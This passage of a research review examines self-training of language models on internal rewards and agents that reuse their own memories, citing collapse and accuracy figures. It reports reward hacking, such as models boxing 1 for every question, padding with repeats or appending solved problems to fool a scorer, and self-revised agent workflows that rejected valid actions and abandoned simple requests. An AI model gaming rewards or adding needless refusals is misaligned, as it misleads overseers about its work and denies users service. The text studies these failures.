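The result for Qwen2.5-3B also conflicts with that of Zhao and colleagues, who used the same model, problems, reward and number of problems per update. They saw accuracy level off near its peak, even over two passes through the problems. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues lowered theirs towards zero during the run, and they report that a rate three times higher made their 7-billion-parameter model improve briefly and then deteriorate. Their 3-billion-parameter model may also have peaked early, since after only 10 updates it scored 81.1% on GSM8K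 and 61.8% on MATH500, slightly more than at the end of the run.

### Which models benefit

The model specialised in mathematics finished with much higher accuracy than it started with under all three rewards. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its extensive mathematical training, but that training may only postpone the decline. Shafayat and colleagues used a larger model from the same series, and its accuracy on the harder DAPO problems peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed.

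The instruction-tuned model, by contrast, had lost accuracy by the first checkpoint. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues blended its weights with those of the base model, which has had no such tuning:

θ_merged = r · θ_instruct + (1 − r) · θ_base

Zhang and colleagues then trained each blend on self-certainty. Blends with r up to 0.15 improved substantially, while the blend with r = 0.2 improved little or not at all. Initial entropy was 0.81 for the base model, 0.49 at r = 0.15, 0.44 at r = 0.2 and 0.38 for the instruction-tuned model. They conclude that a model needs high initial entropy to benefit. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of entropy from that of instruction following, which blending also changes. A model that already puts its answers in the box cannot gain by learning to do so.

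Two other results count against entropy as the deciding factor. The Llama and OLMo models that improved under self-certainty had already been instruction-tuned. And in majority-vote training by He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B began with higher entropy than a fine-tuned model of the same size and family but failed much sooner. By update 200, nearly all of its rewards were wrong, while the fine-tuned model's rewards stayed more than 80% accurate. Perhaps a model's early gains depend on how much its presentation can improve, and how soon it fails depends on how often its votes are right.

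### Longer runs against true labels

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems twice, once with majority votes and once with true labels. At first, the majority-vote run matched or beat the true-label run on three competition tests. Later, its rewards matched the true answers less and less, and test accuracy fell. The reward alone would not have revealed this decline, because it kept rising as the samples agreed more often. Entropy also dropped faster than in the true-label run.

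The team then varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the number of samples and the penalty for moving away from the original model, across five internal rewards. Training eventually degraded under nearly every setting, and the choice of setting mostly affected how soon. Even with the most stable combination for majority voting, training collapsed at around 1,000 updates.

Update counts from different teams are hard to compare because some updates use eight times as many problems as others. The last column below therefore gives the number of problems each run had drawn, including repeats.

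| Run | Model and reward | Decline or collapse | Questions drawn by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, self-certainty | Decline after about 20 updates | 2,600 |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, majority vote | Decline after 400–600 updates | 6,400–9,600 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, self-certainty | None in two passes | 15,000 (whole run) |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, majority vote | Collapse at about 1,000 updates | About 68,000 |

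The spread is so wide that no fixed amount of training is safe across models and settings. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy on several tests peaked at almost the same update, so labels for 1% of the training problems were enough to choose a stopping point. These labels are a form of external validation that the model's own signals could not have replaced.

### How five rewards fail

When He and colleagues compared five rewards on one model, majority voting and self-certainty took the longest to fail, and neither collapsed within a single pass. The other three failed in ways that follow from their formulas.

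One reward is the probability of the whole text, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a 10-token text has a probability of 0.90 and a 100-token text only 0.37, so the model learned to give very short answers. Token-level entropy and average log-probability are averages over the text, which a model can improve by adding predictable words. For example, 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have an average log-probability of −0.105, and adding 100 near-certain repeated tokens would raise it to −0.053. Under both of these rewards, the model padded its answers with repeated text.

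Zhao and colleagues saw the same kinds of failure in their experiments. Answers quickly became shorter when the reward was the log probability of the whole text. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained with an entropy reward, ended up repeating one character whatever the question.

They also tried freezing the model that calculates self-certainty. After about 100 updates, the model in training had learned to append an extra problem, already solved, to each answer, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the scoring model changed along with the model in training. Shafayat and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, since majority votes from a frozen copy kept training stable and fresh votes did not. The results probably differ because a frozen scorer still has to score new text, so training can find text that it scores too highly. A stored vote is a fixed answer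 to a specific question, so extra text cannot change it, but it also stays in place if it is wrong.

### One answer for every question

After 1,200 updates on DAPO, the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained answered 1 to every question. In one of their printed examples, the task was to count the positive perfect squares below 2023 that are divisible by 5. The correct answer is 8 (the squares of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40). Before training, the model reasoned sensibly, working out that the root could be at most 44. After training, it produced the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. It answered a question about a sum of cubes with "drained", a boxed 1 and some stray words, and a question about number bases with a row of slashes and a boxed 1.

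This behaviour earns the maximum majority-vote reward. If 20 of 32 samples give the answer 8, those 20 earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, for an average of 0.63. If all 32 give the answer 1, the average is 1.00, the same as for a model that solves every problem correctly every time.

Training also has little effect on the model once the samples agree. The algorithm compares each sample's reward with the average reward of the other 31. When 20 samples agree, the difference is +0.39 for each sample in the majority and −0.65 for each of the others. When all 32 agree, the difference is zero for every sample. Only the penalty for moving away from the original model can then change the model, and that penalty was very weak in these runs.

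The convergence theorem does not describe this outcome. It assumes that the majority answer to each question stays the same throughout training, and 1 cannot have been the initial majority answer to every question. That answer must have spread from question to question through the shared weights.

Entropy would have been a poor warning sign here. The final answers had narrowed as far as they could, but the words around them were close to random, so the entropy of the text was very high. A clearer sign was that the reward and the divergence from the original model jumped suddenly as accuracy fell.

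Shafayat and colleagues suspect that hard problems speed up the collapse because giving consistent answers to them is much easier than solving them. When they trained only on the easiest third of DAPO, accuracy held up through three passes. The results were similar whether they selected the easy problems with an answer key or by how often the model's samples agreed. The average reward on these problems soon settled at about 0.9, which left little for further training to change.

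### Small training sets and wrong votes

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems separately, so an answer could not spread from one problem to another. Each run lasted 100 rounds and used average log-probability as the reward. In 22 runs, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. In two runs the preferred answer went from wrong to right, and in one it went from right to wrong. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct.

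They next trained with majority votes on random selections of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems. Every run had 600 updates of 32 problems each, so each problem came up 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. Accuracy held up with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. In three repetitions with different random seeds, all of the 512-problem runs collapsed and none of the 32-problem runs did.

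The two teams offer compatible explanations. Shafayat and colleagues point out that with only a few problems, the samples soon agree and the updates shrink to almost nothing, while a large set keeps supplying problems on which the samples still disagree. According to He and colleagues, a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 updates, the divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. The limit between 128 and 512 problems is unlikely to hold in general, because Shafayat and colleagues made ten passes through their set of 919 problems without a collapse.

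Stable training can still teach a model wrong answers. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which more than 40% of its original samples agreed on the same wrong answer. After 100 updates, none of the votes among the model's samples matched a true answer. Training did not collapse, and accuracy on two other competition tests rose. A company that trained its refund assistant this way on a few dozen policy questions could likewise see stable training and better scores on general tests, while the assistant gave the wrong answer "30 days" more consistently.

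### The Model Collapse Step

The timing of a collapse may help developers choose a model for further training. He et al. define the Model Collapse Step as the update at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during majority-vote training. Reward accuracy is the share of rewards that match those an answer key would give, so it approaches zero when the samples converge on wrong answers. A model that collapses later probably started with more accurate votes, so it should gain more from training on true labels.

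The team tested this on seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The later a model collapsed, the more it gained from one pass of training on true labels. The collapse step predicted these gains at least as well as the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 did. With settings chosen for speed, the seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 updates. These seven runs used 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for the training on true labels.

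The correlation rests on only seven models, three that failed almost at once and four that lasted more than 100 updates. Much of it could come from the gap between these two groups, which would make the measure less useful for choosing between two good models. He et al. also present the measure as needing no true labels. That is true of the training, but calculating reward accuracy as they define it requires labels. Without an answer key, a developer would have to watch for something else, such as the sudden jump in reward that Shafayat et al. observed.

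### From small mathematics models to systems in use

Within the range tested, larger models did not reliably avoid collapse. Shafayat and colleagues saw the same collapse on DAPO with a 14-billion-parameter model as with the smaller one. When Zhao and colleagues applied their small-model training recipe to models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, it failed immediately. The models solved the given problem and then went on to an unrelated one. Zhao and colleagues had to simplify the prompt, reduce the learning rate and draw more samples. A far larger model would probably start with more accurate votes, which could delay collapse considerably, but we can't estimate by how much from these experiments.

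Deployed systems also seldom learn from internal feedback alone. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, for example, used rewards based on verified answers, according to He and colleagues. The experiments isolate the effect of internal feedback when no other signal counteracts it. They can therefore identify a failure that developers should look for, but not how much internal feedback a system can tolerate when it also learns from external signals.

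Mathematics is also unusually convenient for this research because each problem ends in one short answer that a program can extract and count. A reply to an annoyed customer has no such answer, so researchers would need a rule for deciding which replies count as the same before they could take a majority vote.

The most important difference for the refund assistant is that correct answers in mathematics don't change. Researchers noticed each of these collapses because test scores fell, but a company that tests against an outdated answer key would get no such warning.

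## Experiments on agents that reuse their own records

A system can stagnate without training. Xiong and colleagues tested an agent, a language model that carries out tasks in steps, on questions about hospital records. The agent saved a record of every task it attempted, so its store grew from 100 records to 2,411. It answered 13.0% of the questions correctly, while a copy with the same weights that kept only the original 100 records answered 16.9% correctly. Such experiments mostly measure success on tasks, which is a form of accuracy. None of the experiments below changed a fact partway through a run, so they don't show how long an outdated fact survives in a store.

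### How an error enters a store and returns

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, distinguish records, which list what the agent did and how the task ended, from rules, which are general lessons that the model derives from several records. The table follows a mistake by the refund assistant after the company cuts its return window to 14 days.

| Step | What the refund assistant does | What happens to the error |
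|---|---|---|
| Execute a task | Approves a return on day 20 | It enters from the model's weights |
| Store the record | Saves the ticket as resolved | It becomes an example for similar tickets |
| Derive a rule | Writes "Approve returns up to day 30" | It now applies to every return |
| Retrieve | Adds the rule to the input for a new ticket | It returns |
| Execute again | Approves a return on day 25 | It produces a new record that seems to confirm the rule |

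The third step can also introduce an error even when every record is correct. Suppose staff accepted a return on day 20 because the shoes were faulty. If the rule leaves out the fault, the assistant will accept any return on day 20.

Error propagation occurs when an agent retrieves a faulty record or rule and repeats the mistake. Wang and colleagues use "error reproduction" for a less direct process, in which a faulty rule shapes new records and the model then derives the same error from them. Deleting a faulty rule may therefore not remove the error. If staff delete the 30-day rule, the tickets that the assistant handled under it remain, and the model can derive the rule from them again.

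The paper splits the risk from one round of rule-writing into three probabilities. The first, q, is the probability that the source records include one from a task where the agent had a faulty rule in its input. The second, α, is the probability that the new rule is then faulty too, and the third, η, is the probability that the store accepts that faulty rule. The probability that all three happen is qαη. For example, it is 0.18 when q = 0.5, α = 0.4 and η = 0.9. Excluding the affected records lowers q, and a good check before storage lowers η. The formula covers a single round and doesn't imply that errors build up over many rounds.

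### Copying good and bad examples

Xiong and colleagues ran three agents, mostly on the model GPT-4o-mini. The hospital agent worked through 2,392 tasks. The second agent, which plans a car's path for the next three seconds, worked through 2,000. The third, which sorts network traffic into 34 types, nearly all of them attacks, worked through 1,200. The table gives their success rates in percent under four policies for adding records.

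| What the agent added to its store | Hospital records | Driving | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks that passed a check against the true answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

A test on the driving agent is more convincing evidence of copying than the close match between new and stored outputs on similar tasks, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers. When the team kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's own paths with the true ones, success rose immediately. The gap between the two versions widened during the run when the agent stored everything, or everything that a language model approved. Both versions retrieved examples of the same tasks, so the gap must come from errors in the stored paths and not from the size of the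 store.

Bad examples do harm even without a feedback loop. When the team added random errors to the driving agent's initial records and let it store nothing new, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks.

The check against true answers stands in for a human reviewer, so it is external validation. The language model's approval is mostly internal feedback, and it helped far more on hospital records than on the other two tasks, possibly because the hospital agent runs its code on the database. The agent is instructed to look at the results before it declares a task finished. This declaration served as the approval, so the approval could reflect some outside information, such as an error message from the program.

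### Deleting records

Deleting records can also help, but it depends on the same judgement, and a judge that misreads results can discard the best examples in the store. Xiong and colleagues deleted a record if the agent had retrieved it at least five times and the tasks that used it had gone badly on average. When they judged results against true answers, success rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records, from 50.9% to 51.8% in driving and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network traffic. When a language model judged the results, success rose by less than one point on hospital records but fell from 37.0% to 34.0% in driving and from 60.7% to 53.1% on network traffic.

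A simpler policy deletes records that the agent has rarely retrieved over the last 200 or 300 tasks. Combined with checks against true answers, it cut the hospital agent's store from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering accuracy.

The team also simulated a change in an agent's work by sorting the hospital and driving tasks into three groups of similar tasks and presenting one group after another. With checks against true answers, the agents generally performed about as well as they had on a mixed sequence. But the correct answer to each task stayed the same, so the experiment did not test what happens when a once-correct record becomes a bad example, such as after a company shortens its refund window.

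### Stored rules against temporary rules

Wang and colleagues compared four memory designs. Three keep records, rules, or both. The fourth, which they call Anti-Persistence, keeps only records. It writes any rules for the current task and discards them afterwards. Before each task, it chooses whether to use the records directly, extract patterns of action from successes, write a plan from successes, or write warnings from failures. It scores each option by how well it worked on up to ten similar past tasks, subtracts a little for any extra call to the model, and adds a bonus for options it has seldom tried.

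The team tested these designs with three open models on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and ScienceWorld (elementary science experiments in text). In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. It then attempted separate test tasks with its memory frozen. The simulator determined whether each attempt succeeded, so the records contained an external signal, but the model had to work out for itself why an attempt succeeded or failed.

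The table gives success rates in percent after ten rounds, averaged over three random seeds. The agent without memory is ReAct, a standard design that alternates between reasoning and acting.

| Model | Benchmark | No memory | Records | Rules | Both | Temporary rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
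| Llama-4-Scout | ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | WebShop | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | ALFWorld | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | WebShop | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
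| Average | | 40.6 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

Temporary rules did better than the other three designs in eight of the nine settings. They needed slightly fewer model calls on average, because the agent sometimes used the records directly or finished in fewer steps. Records alone did better than rules alone in seven settings, and better than records and rules together in seven.

The title *More Memory, Worse Agents* overstates these results. All four designs had a higher average success rate than the agent without memory. Only one result in the table was below the no-memory baseline: Llama scored 7.2% on ScienceWorld with both records and rules, compared with 9.4% without memory. The ScienceWorld test has 60 tasks, so that shortfall is little more than one task per run. The gap between 7.2% with both and 20.0% with records alone is harder to dismiss, because it is nearly eight tasks.

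Bad rules may not fully explain that gap. With both records and rules in memory, Llama averaged only 1.15 model calls per ScienceWorld task, compared with 5.25 with records alone, so it was apparently giving up almost at once. Short attempts can't fully explain the low score either, since Llama averaged only 1.33 calls with rules alone and still succeeded on 18.9% of tasks. The rules may also have taken up input space that useful records would otherwise have filled.

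Gemma had the opposite result on ScienceWorld, scoring 56.3% when storing both and 54.1% with temporary rules. This difference also amounts to only about one task, and the temporary-rule results had a standard deviation of 6.3 points across the three seeds. But Gemma also scored higher when storing both than when storing only records on ScienceWorld and WebShop. Gemma had the highest score without memory on all three benchmarks, so a stronger model may write better rules or apply them more carefully. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

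### What the comparison shows about error reproduction

The designs differ in more than whether they store rules, so Wang and colleagues also ran a narrower comparison. Both versions wrote rules for the current task, but one discarded them and the other stored them for later tasks. Discarding the rules instead of storing them raised Llama's success rate from 26.7% to 54.7% on ALFWorld and from 34.0% to 46.3% on WebShop. Qwen gained 3.3 and 6.7 points on the same benchmarks. Storing the rules removed the benefit of memory for Llama on ALFWorld, where the agent without memory had scored 29.3%.

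This is good evidence that stored rules can hurt performance, but it doesn't show that reproducing errors are the cause, since an agent can also fail by applying a correct rule to the wrong task. To look for reproduction directly, the team traced each new rule's ancestry by identifying which rules had been in the agent's input when it created the records behind that rule. They flagged a rule if the success rate was at least five percentage points lower on test tasks where the agent retrieved it than on those where it didn't. In most of six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged than rules without one, by up to 55 percentage points.

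That pattern fits error reproduction but has other explanations. If agents retrieve certain rules mainly for hard tasks, those rules will get flagged even when they are sound, and so will new rules that come from the same tasks. Wang and colleagues present the analysis as descriptive for this reason. A stronger test would be to plant a known error in a rule, delete the rule after a few rounds and check whether the same error reappears.

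A smaller experiment did include planted errors, but it measured only their immediate effect. GPT-5.5 wrote a correct and an incorrect version of each rule in a set, and Qwen attempted 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Qwen succeeded on 23% of the tasks without rules, 40% with the correct rules and 20% with the incorrect ones. Compared with having no rules, it completed about five more tasks with the correct rules and about one fewer with the incorrect ones. The agent kept no new rules, so the errors could not carry over into later ones.

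These numbers also show how much an agent loses by discarding good rules. Filtering rules to try to keep only the good ones had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 screened new rules for WebShop before storage, success with stored rules rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened rules to the temporary-rule design lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

### Whether agents use their stored lessons

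An error in a rule can spread only if the agent acts on the rule. To test whether agents do this, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the agents' memory and checked whether success changed. (This is not the team that trained models on self-certainty.) Their study, *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, covers four agent designs, 13 models and nine sets of tasks.

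The team altered records of past attempts by deleting their content, shuffling their steps or replacing them with records of unrelated tasks. Success usually dropped sharply, especially with empty or unrelated records. These results support the finding that agents follow retrieved examples, and they come from changing the examples rather than from a correlation.

Agents responded much less to condensed lessons, which are summaries and rules of thumb drawn from earlier attempts. Success often stayed about the same when the team corrupted these lessons, replaced them with irrelevant ones or filled the space with symbols such as "%$#&". The same happened with ReasoningBank, a design that stores only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered its success on four kinds of web task, but replacing them with meaningless symbols made little difference. Some of the apparent benefit of a lesson may therefore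 come from having a block of text in that space rather than from its content.

This seems to conflict with the large losses from stored rules that Wang and colleagues measured. One explanation is that lessons can help on some tasks and hurt on others, leaving the average unchanged. Zhao and colleagues found many tasks on which an agent succeeded without lessons and failed with them. On shopping tasks, 79% of these failures by Qwen3-32B occurred because a lesson distracted the agent from its goal. On map tasks, half of those by Gemini-2.5-Flash occurred because the agent accepted a conclusion without checking it.

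The content of the lessons probably also matters. Zhao and colleagues describe many of the condensed lessons as too vague to guide action, while the correct and incorrect rules in the AppWorld experiment were specific procedures. On questions that mainly require knowledge, changing the records or the lessons often had little effect, presumably because the model could answer from its weights.

If staff add a corrective lesson to the refund assistant's store but leave the old tickets in place, the assistant may copy the tickets and ignore the lesson. Zhao and colleagues didn't test contradictory memories, so this is an inference from how differently agents responded to records and lessons.

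### Repeated self-critique

In the shortest version of the cycle, the only record is the model's previous answer. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) repeatedly asked three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to improve their last answer. The study ran 144 sequences of ten rounds each on arithmetic, programming, explanation and reflection tasks. Half of the sequences had no outside information, and the other half included one check at round 3, such as doing a calculation or verifying a fact.

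The main measure is normalized edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one answer into the next, adjusted for length. Without a check, the average fell 55%, from 0.193 in rounds 1 and 2 to 0.087 in rounds 6 and 7. The drop was 84% for Claude 3 Haiku, 59% for GPT-4o-mini and 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the sequences with a check, the average rose 28%, from 0.148 at round 2 to 0.190 at round 4.

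The distance between two versions of an answer measures how much the wording changed, not whether the answer was corrected. If the correct return period is 14 days, replacing "30" with "14" in "You may return goods within 30 days." corrects the answer but changes only two of 36 characters, for a distance of about 0.06. Rewriting the sentence as "Customers have 30 days to send items back" produces a much larger distance and leaves the answer wrong. A low distance can also mean that the answer was already correct and didn't need to change.

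Accuracy is therefore the more useful result. DeVilling found that accuracy stayed the same or declined slightly over the rounds on the arithmetic and programming tasks without a check. He doesn't report how the check affected accuracy, so the 28% increase shows only that the models rewrote more after they received new information. Trials that compare accuracy with and without outside checks are better evidence of their value.

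The instructions may also explain part of the 55% drop. Outside the checking round, the models had to improve their answers without adding new information, which limits how much an answer can change. Although the average fell, only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 sequences without a check settled by the study's own standard, a three-round average below 0.05. The study supports the claim that these small models gained nothing from rereading their own answers, but it doesn't establish the general limit on language models that DeVilling proposes.

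### Losing old abilities while gaining new ones

An agent can also get worse at its old work as it adapts to new work. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, which covers agents that revise their workflows, skills, memories or weights. In the first three cases, the model's weights stay fixed.

The workflow experiment used simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A model first built a workflow (the sequence of steps and prompts that the agent follows) for simple requests, then revised it repeatedly to handle complex ones. The revisions added more and more checks, which made sense for long, complicated requests. But the checks also rejected unusual actions that were valid, and the agent sometimes gave up on simple requests that it could have completed.

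When GPT-5.1 made the revisions, the final workflow succeeded on 41.8% of simple requests and 23.9% of complex ones. A second version received the same feedback but also had to preserve the original workflow's goals and constraints. It succeeded on 52.8% of simple requests and 33.4% of complex ones, so protecting old abilities didn't prevent the agent from gaining new ones. Because these figures compare two methods after adaptation, the 11-point difference on simple requests measures the benefit of protection, not how much the agent lost from its starting point.

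The other effects were smaller. In one experiment, an agent with limited space for skills learned algebra, then geometry, then number theory, and dropped its least-used skills when it ran out of space. With GPT-4o mini, its final algebra score was 82.6%, compared with 84.4% when it merged related skills and protected useful old ones. Similar protection for memory reduced what Yu and colleagues call the average retention gap on old tasks from 2.3% to 0.7%.

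This seems to conflict with the finding of Xiong and colleagues that agents can delete rarely used records with little harm. The results may differ because only Yu and colleagues went back to earlier tasks after the work changed. Xiong and colleagues presented their three groups of tasks one after another and never returned to the first, so they couldn't detect a loss on earlier tasks. A refund assistant that handles mostly exchanges for six months could lose useful records about refunds in the same way, and the company would notice only when customers started asking for refunds again.

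## Tests of whether a narrowed system can still adapt

An agent that loses old abilities while it gains new ones is still adapting. Whether a system can adapt after its outputs have narrowed depends on what it has to adapt to. It may have to answer an unfamiliar question, learn a new task from further training, follow an instruction to depart from its usual answer, or take up a fact that has changed. A system can have one of these abilities and lack another. For example, the refund assistant could learn to handle exchanges but keep telling customers that they have 30 days. Researchers have tested all four abilities, though mostly in models narrowed by something other than internal feedback.

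### Answering unfamiliar questions

A model can become more accurate on a single try while the range of problems it can solve in many tries shrinks. Suppose it solves one problem on 50% of tries and another on 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 0.26 to 0.45, but average pass@256 falls from almost 1 to 0.61.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models from the Qwen and Llama families with versions trained with rewards for correct final answers. They tested both on six sets of mathematics problems, allowing k attempts per problem. The trained versions did better at k = 1, but the original models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the set than its trained version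 at k = 128.

A model given so many tries might reach some correct answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the models could solve. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did for 23. The researchers conclude that this kind of training makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems that a model could solve.

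These rewards came from an answer key, so external validation can narrow a model too. A fall in pass@k therefore does not prove that a model has learned from its own judgement. Internal feedback may differ only in narrowing a model faster. Entropy fell more quickly in the majority-vote run than in the matching run with true labels.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the measurement but dispute the conclusion. Training usually draws about eight samples per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the success rate is probably near 1/8, and pass@256 is so close to 1 that further training on the problem can't noticeably raise it. Continued updates still concentrate probability on the solutions the model already favours, and through the shared weights they can make solutions to other problems less likely. Chen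 and colleagues call this overtraining.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%. The drop is a net figure, because some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 samples became solvable early in training, while a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable.

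The newly solvable problems are weak evidence by themselves. A problem with a true success rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 77% chance of yielding no success in 256 samples, so the original model might have solved some of them with a few hundred more. In a second, more convincing experiment, the team updated the model only on problems with no correct sample among the eight, and pass@256 on the harder tests rose above that of the original model. Updating only on problems that the model often solved tended to lower pass@256. If all eight samples are wrong, an update can only make those answers less likely, which leaves more probability for answers the model has not tried.

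Chen and colleagues turned this into a training method that gives most weight to unsolved problems. The trained model's pass@256 matched or exceeded the original model's on all four tests. On a 2025 competition it reached 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the original model and 46.7% after GRPO, a standard training algorithm. The competition has only 30 problems, so the new method solved three more than the original model, and GRPO solved two fewer. The new method also lost some single-try accuracy relative to GRPO. On one of the harder tests, its pass@1 was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO.

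Both teams found that after ordinary training on true answers, a model can solve fewer problems when given many attempts. They disagree on whether the training also adds new abilities. The results with restricted updates suggest that it can, at least in the one 7-billion-parameter model tested this way. The practical importance depends on how the final answer is chosen. Pass@256 matters a great deal when a program can check 256 attempts at a proof, but it matters less for the refund assistant, which gives a customer one reply to a question about a return.

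The closest evidence on internal feedback comes from He and colleagues, who trained a model separately on each of six mathematics problems, with average log-probability as the reward. On all six, the highest-reward sample was usually wrong, so training strengthened wrong answers. Yet the model's answers to two problems it had not been trained on went from wrong to right.

The model's answers to these two problems had also changed from wrong to right in earlier runs, when the team trained it directly on each one, and its highest-reward samples on them were usually correct already. The experiment therefore shows that strengthening wrong answers to one question can lead the model to answer another correctly when it was already close to doing so, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

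Similarly, in one run, majority-vote training on 40 competition problems raised accuracy on those problems and on a different competition. Sharpening on a small set evidently does not stop a model from improving on unfamiliar mathematics questions, although the collapses in longer runs show that the benefit can end.

### Learning a new task

Plasticity is harder to test because testing it requires a second round of training. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics or physics, then started a new round of reinforcement learning on HoVer-hard, a set of claims that a model can verify only by combining several facts. They measured accuracy on the new task over 400 updates.

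A model first trained on mathematics with ordinary reinforcement learning dropped to about 0% accuracy on HoVer-hard within 40 updates and stayed there. One first trained on physics reached 19.9%. The team compared these models with models trained using a method they call Fast-Slow Training, which alternates weight updates with automatic rewriting of the prompts. The prompts can then hold much of what is specific to a task, so the weights have less to learn. A model trained on mathematics this way went on to learn HoVer-hard about as well as a model with no earlier training. The physics model trained this way reached 24.2% and was still improving at the end.

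Both kinds of model went through the same ordinary training in the second phase, so the difference must come from the weights left by the first. The drop to 0% is still puzzling, because a model that had only lost plasticity would stay near its starting accuracy. Training may have broken down in some other way. For example, the model may have produced answers that the checking program could not read. An accuracy curve isn't enough to tell such a breakdown from an inability to learn.

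Tiwari and colleagues also ran a single training run that switched tasks every 200 updates, from HoVer to predicting the output of computer programs and then to physics. Ordinary reinforcement learning learned the first task but almost stalled on the second, where its accuracy rose from 18.5% to a peak of 21.1%. Fast-Slow Training reached 39.8% on that task. Ordinary training partly recovered on physics, so it had not permanently lost the ability to learn. Fast-Slow Training also kept rewriting its prompts throughout the run, so its lead reflects both better-preserved weights and a second way to adapt. The two-phase test is therefore cleaner evidence on plasticity.

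Neither test isolates the effect of narrowing. The team measured accuracy and how far each model's outputs diverged from the original model's. At the same reward, Fast-Slow Training reduced this divergence by up to 70%, but a model can diverge widely without its outputs becoming less varied. The rewards in both tests also came from outside verifiers, so the results show that external validation does not protect plasticity either.

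### Conflicting evidence on entropy

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) connects poor later learning to low entropy more directly. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems with worked solutions from another model and saved versions after 1.0 to 5.8 passes through the data. They then trained each version on new problems with 400 updates of reinforcement learning, using unit tests to compute the reward.

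More fine-tuning improved the model's initial accuracy but worsened its performance during reinforcement learning. As fine-tuning increased from 1.0 to 5.8 passes, initial pass@1 rose from 15.1% to 18.7%, while next-token entropy fell from 0.227 to 0.120 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The highest pass@10 during reinforcement learning fell from 80.6% to 48.1%.

Aphale and Liu attribute the failure to problems on which all eight samples earn the same reward, which leaves the model no learning signal. If each sample succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. The most heavily fine-tuned version began with a success rate of 18.7%, which makes the chance 19%. The chance passes one half when p falls below about 8.3%, and it reaches 85% at 2.0%, the pass@1 to which that version had dropped by update 200 in one run. This explains well why the model then struggled to recover,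 but it doesn't explain the initial drop, since a problem without a learning signal should leave the model roughly unchanged.

The size of the effect also depends on the evaluation. The peak scores come from 20 samples on each of 40 problems. When Aphale and Liu drew 128 samples per problem, pass@10 after reinforcement learning was 0.597 for the version with the least fine-tuning and 0.553 for the one with the most. The version with the least fine-tuning still scored higher, but by 4 points instead of 33. Both versions had scored higher before reinforcement learning, at 0.663 and 0.700.

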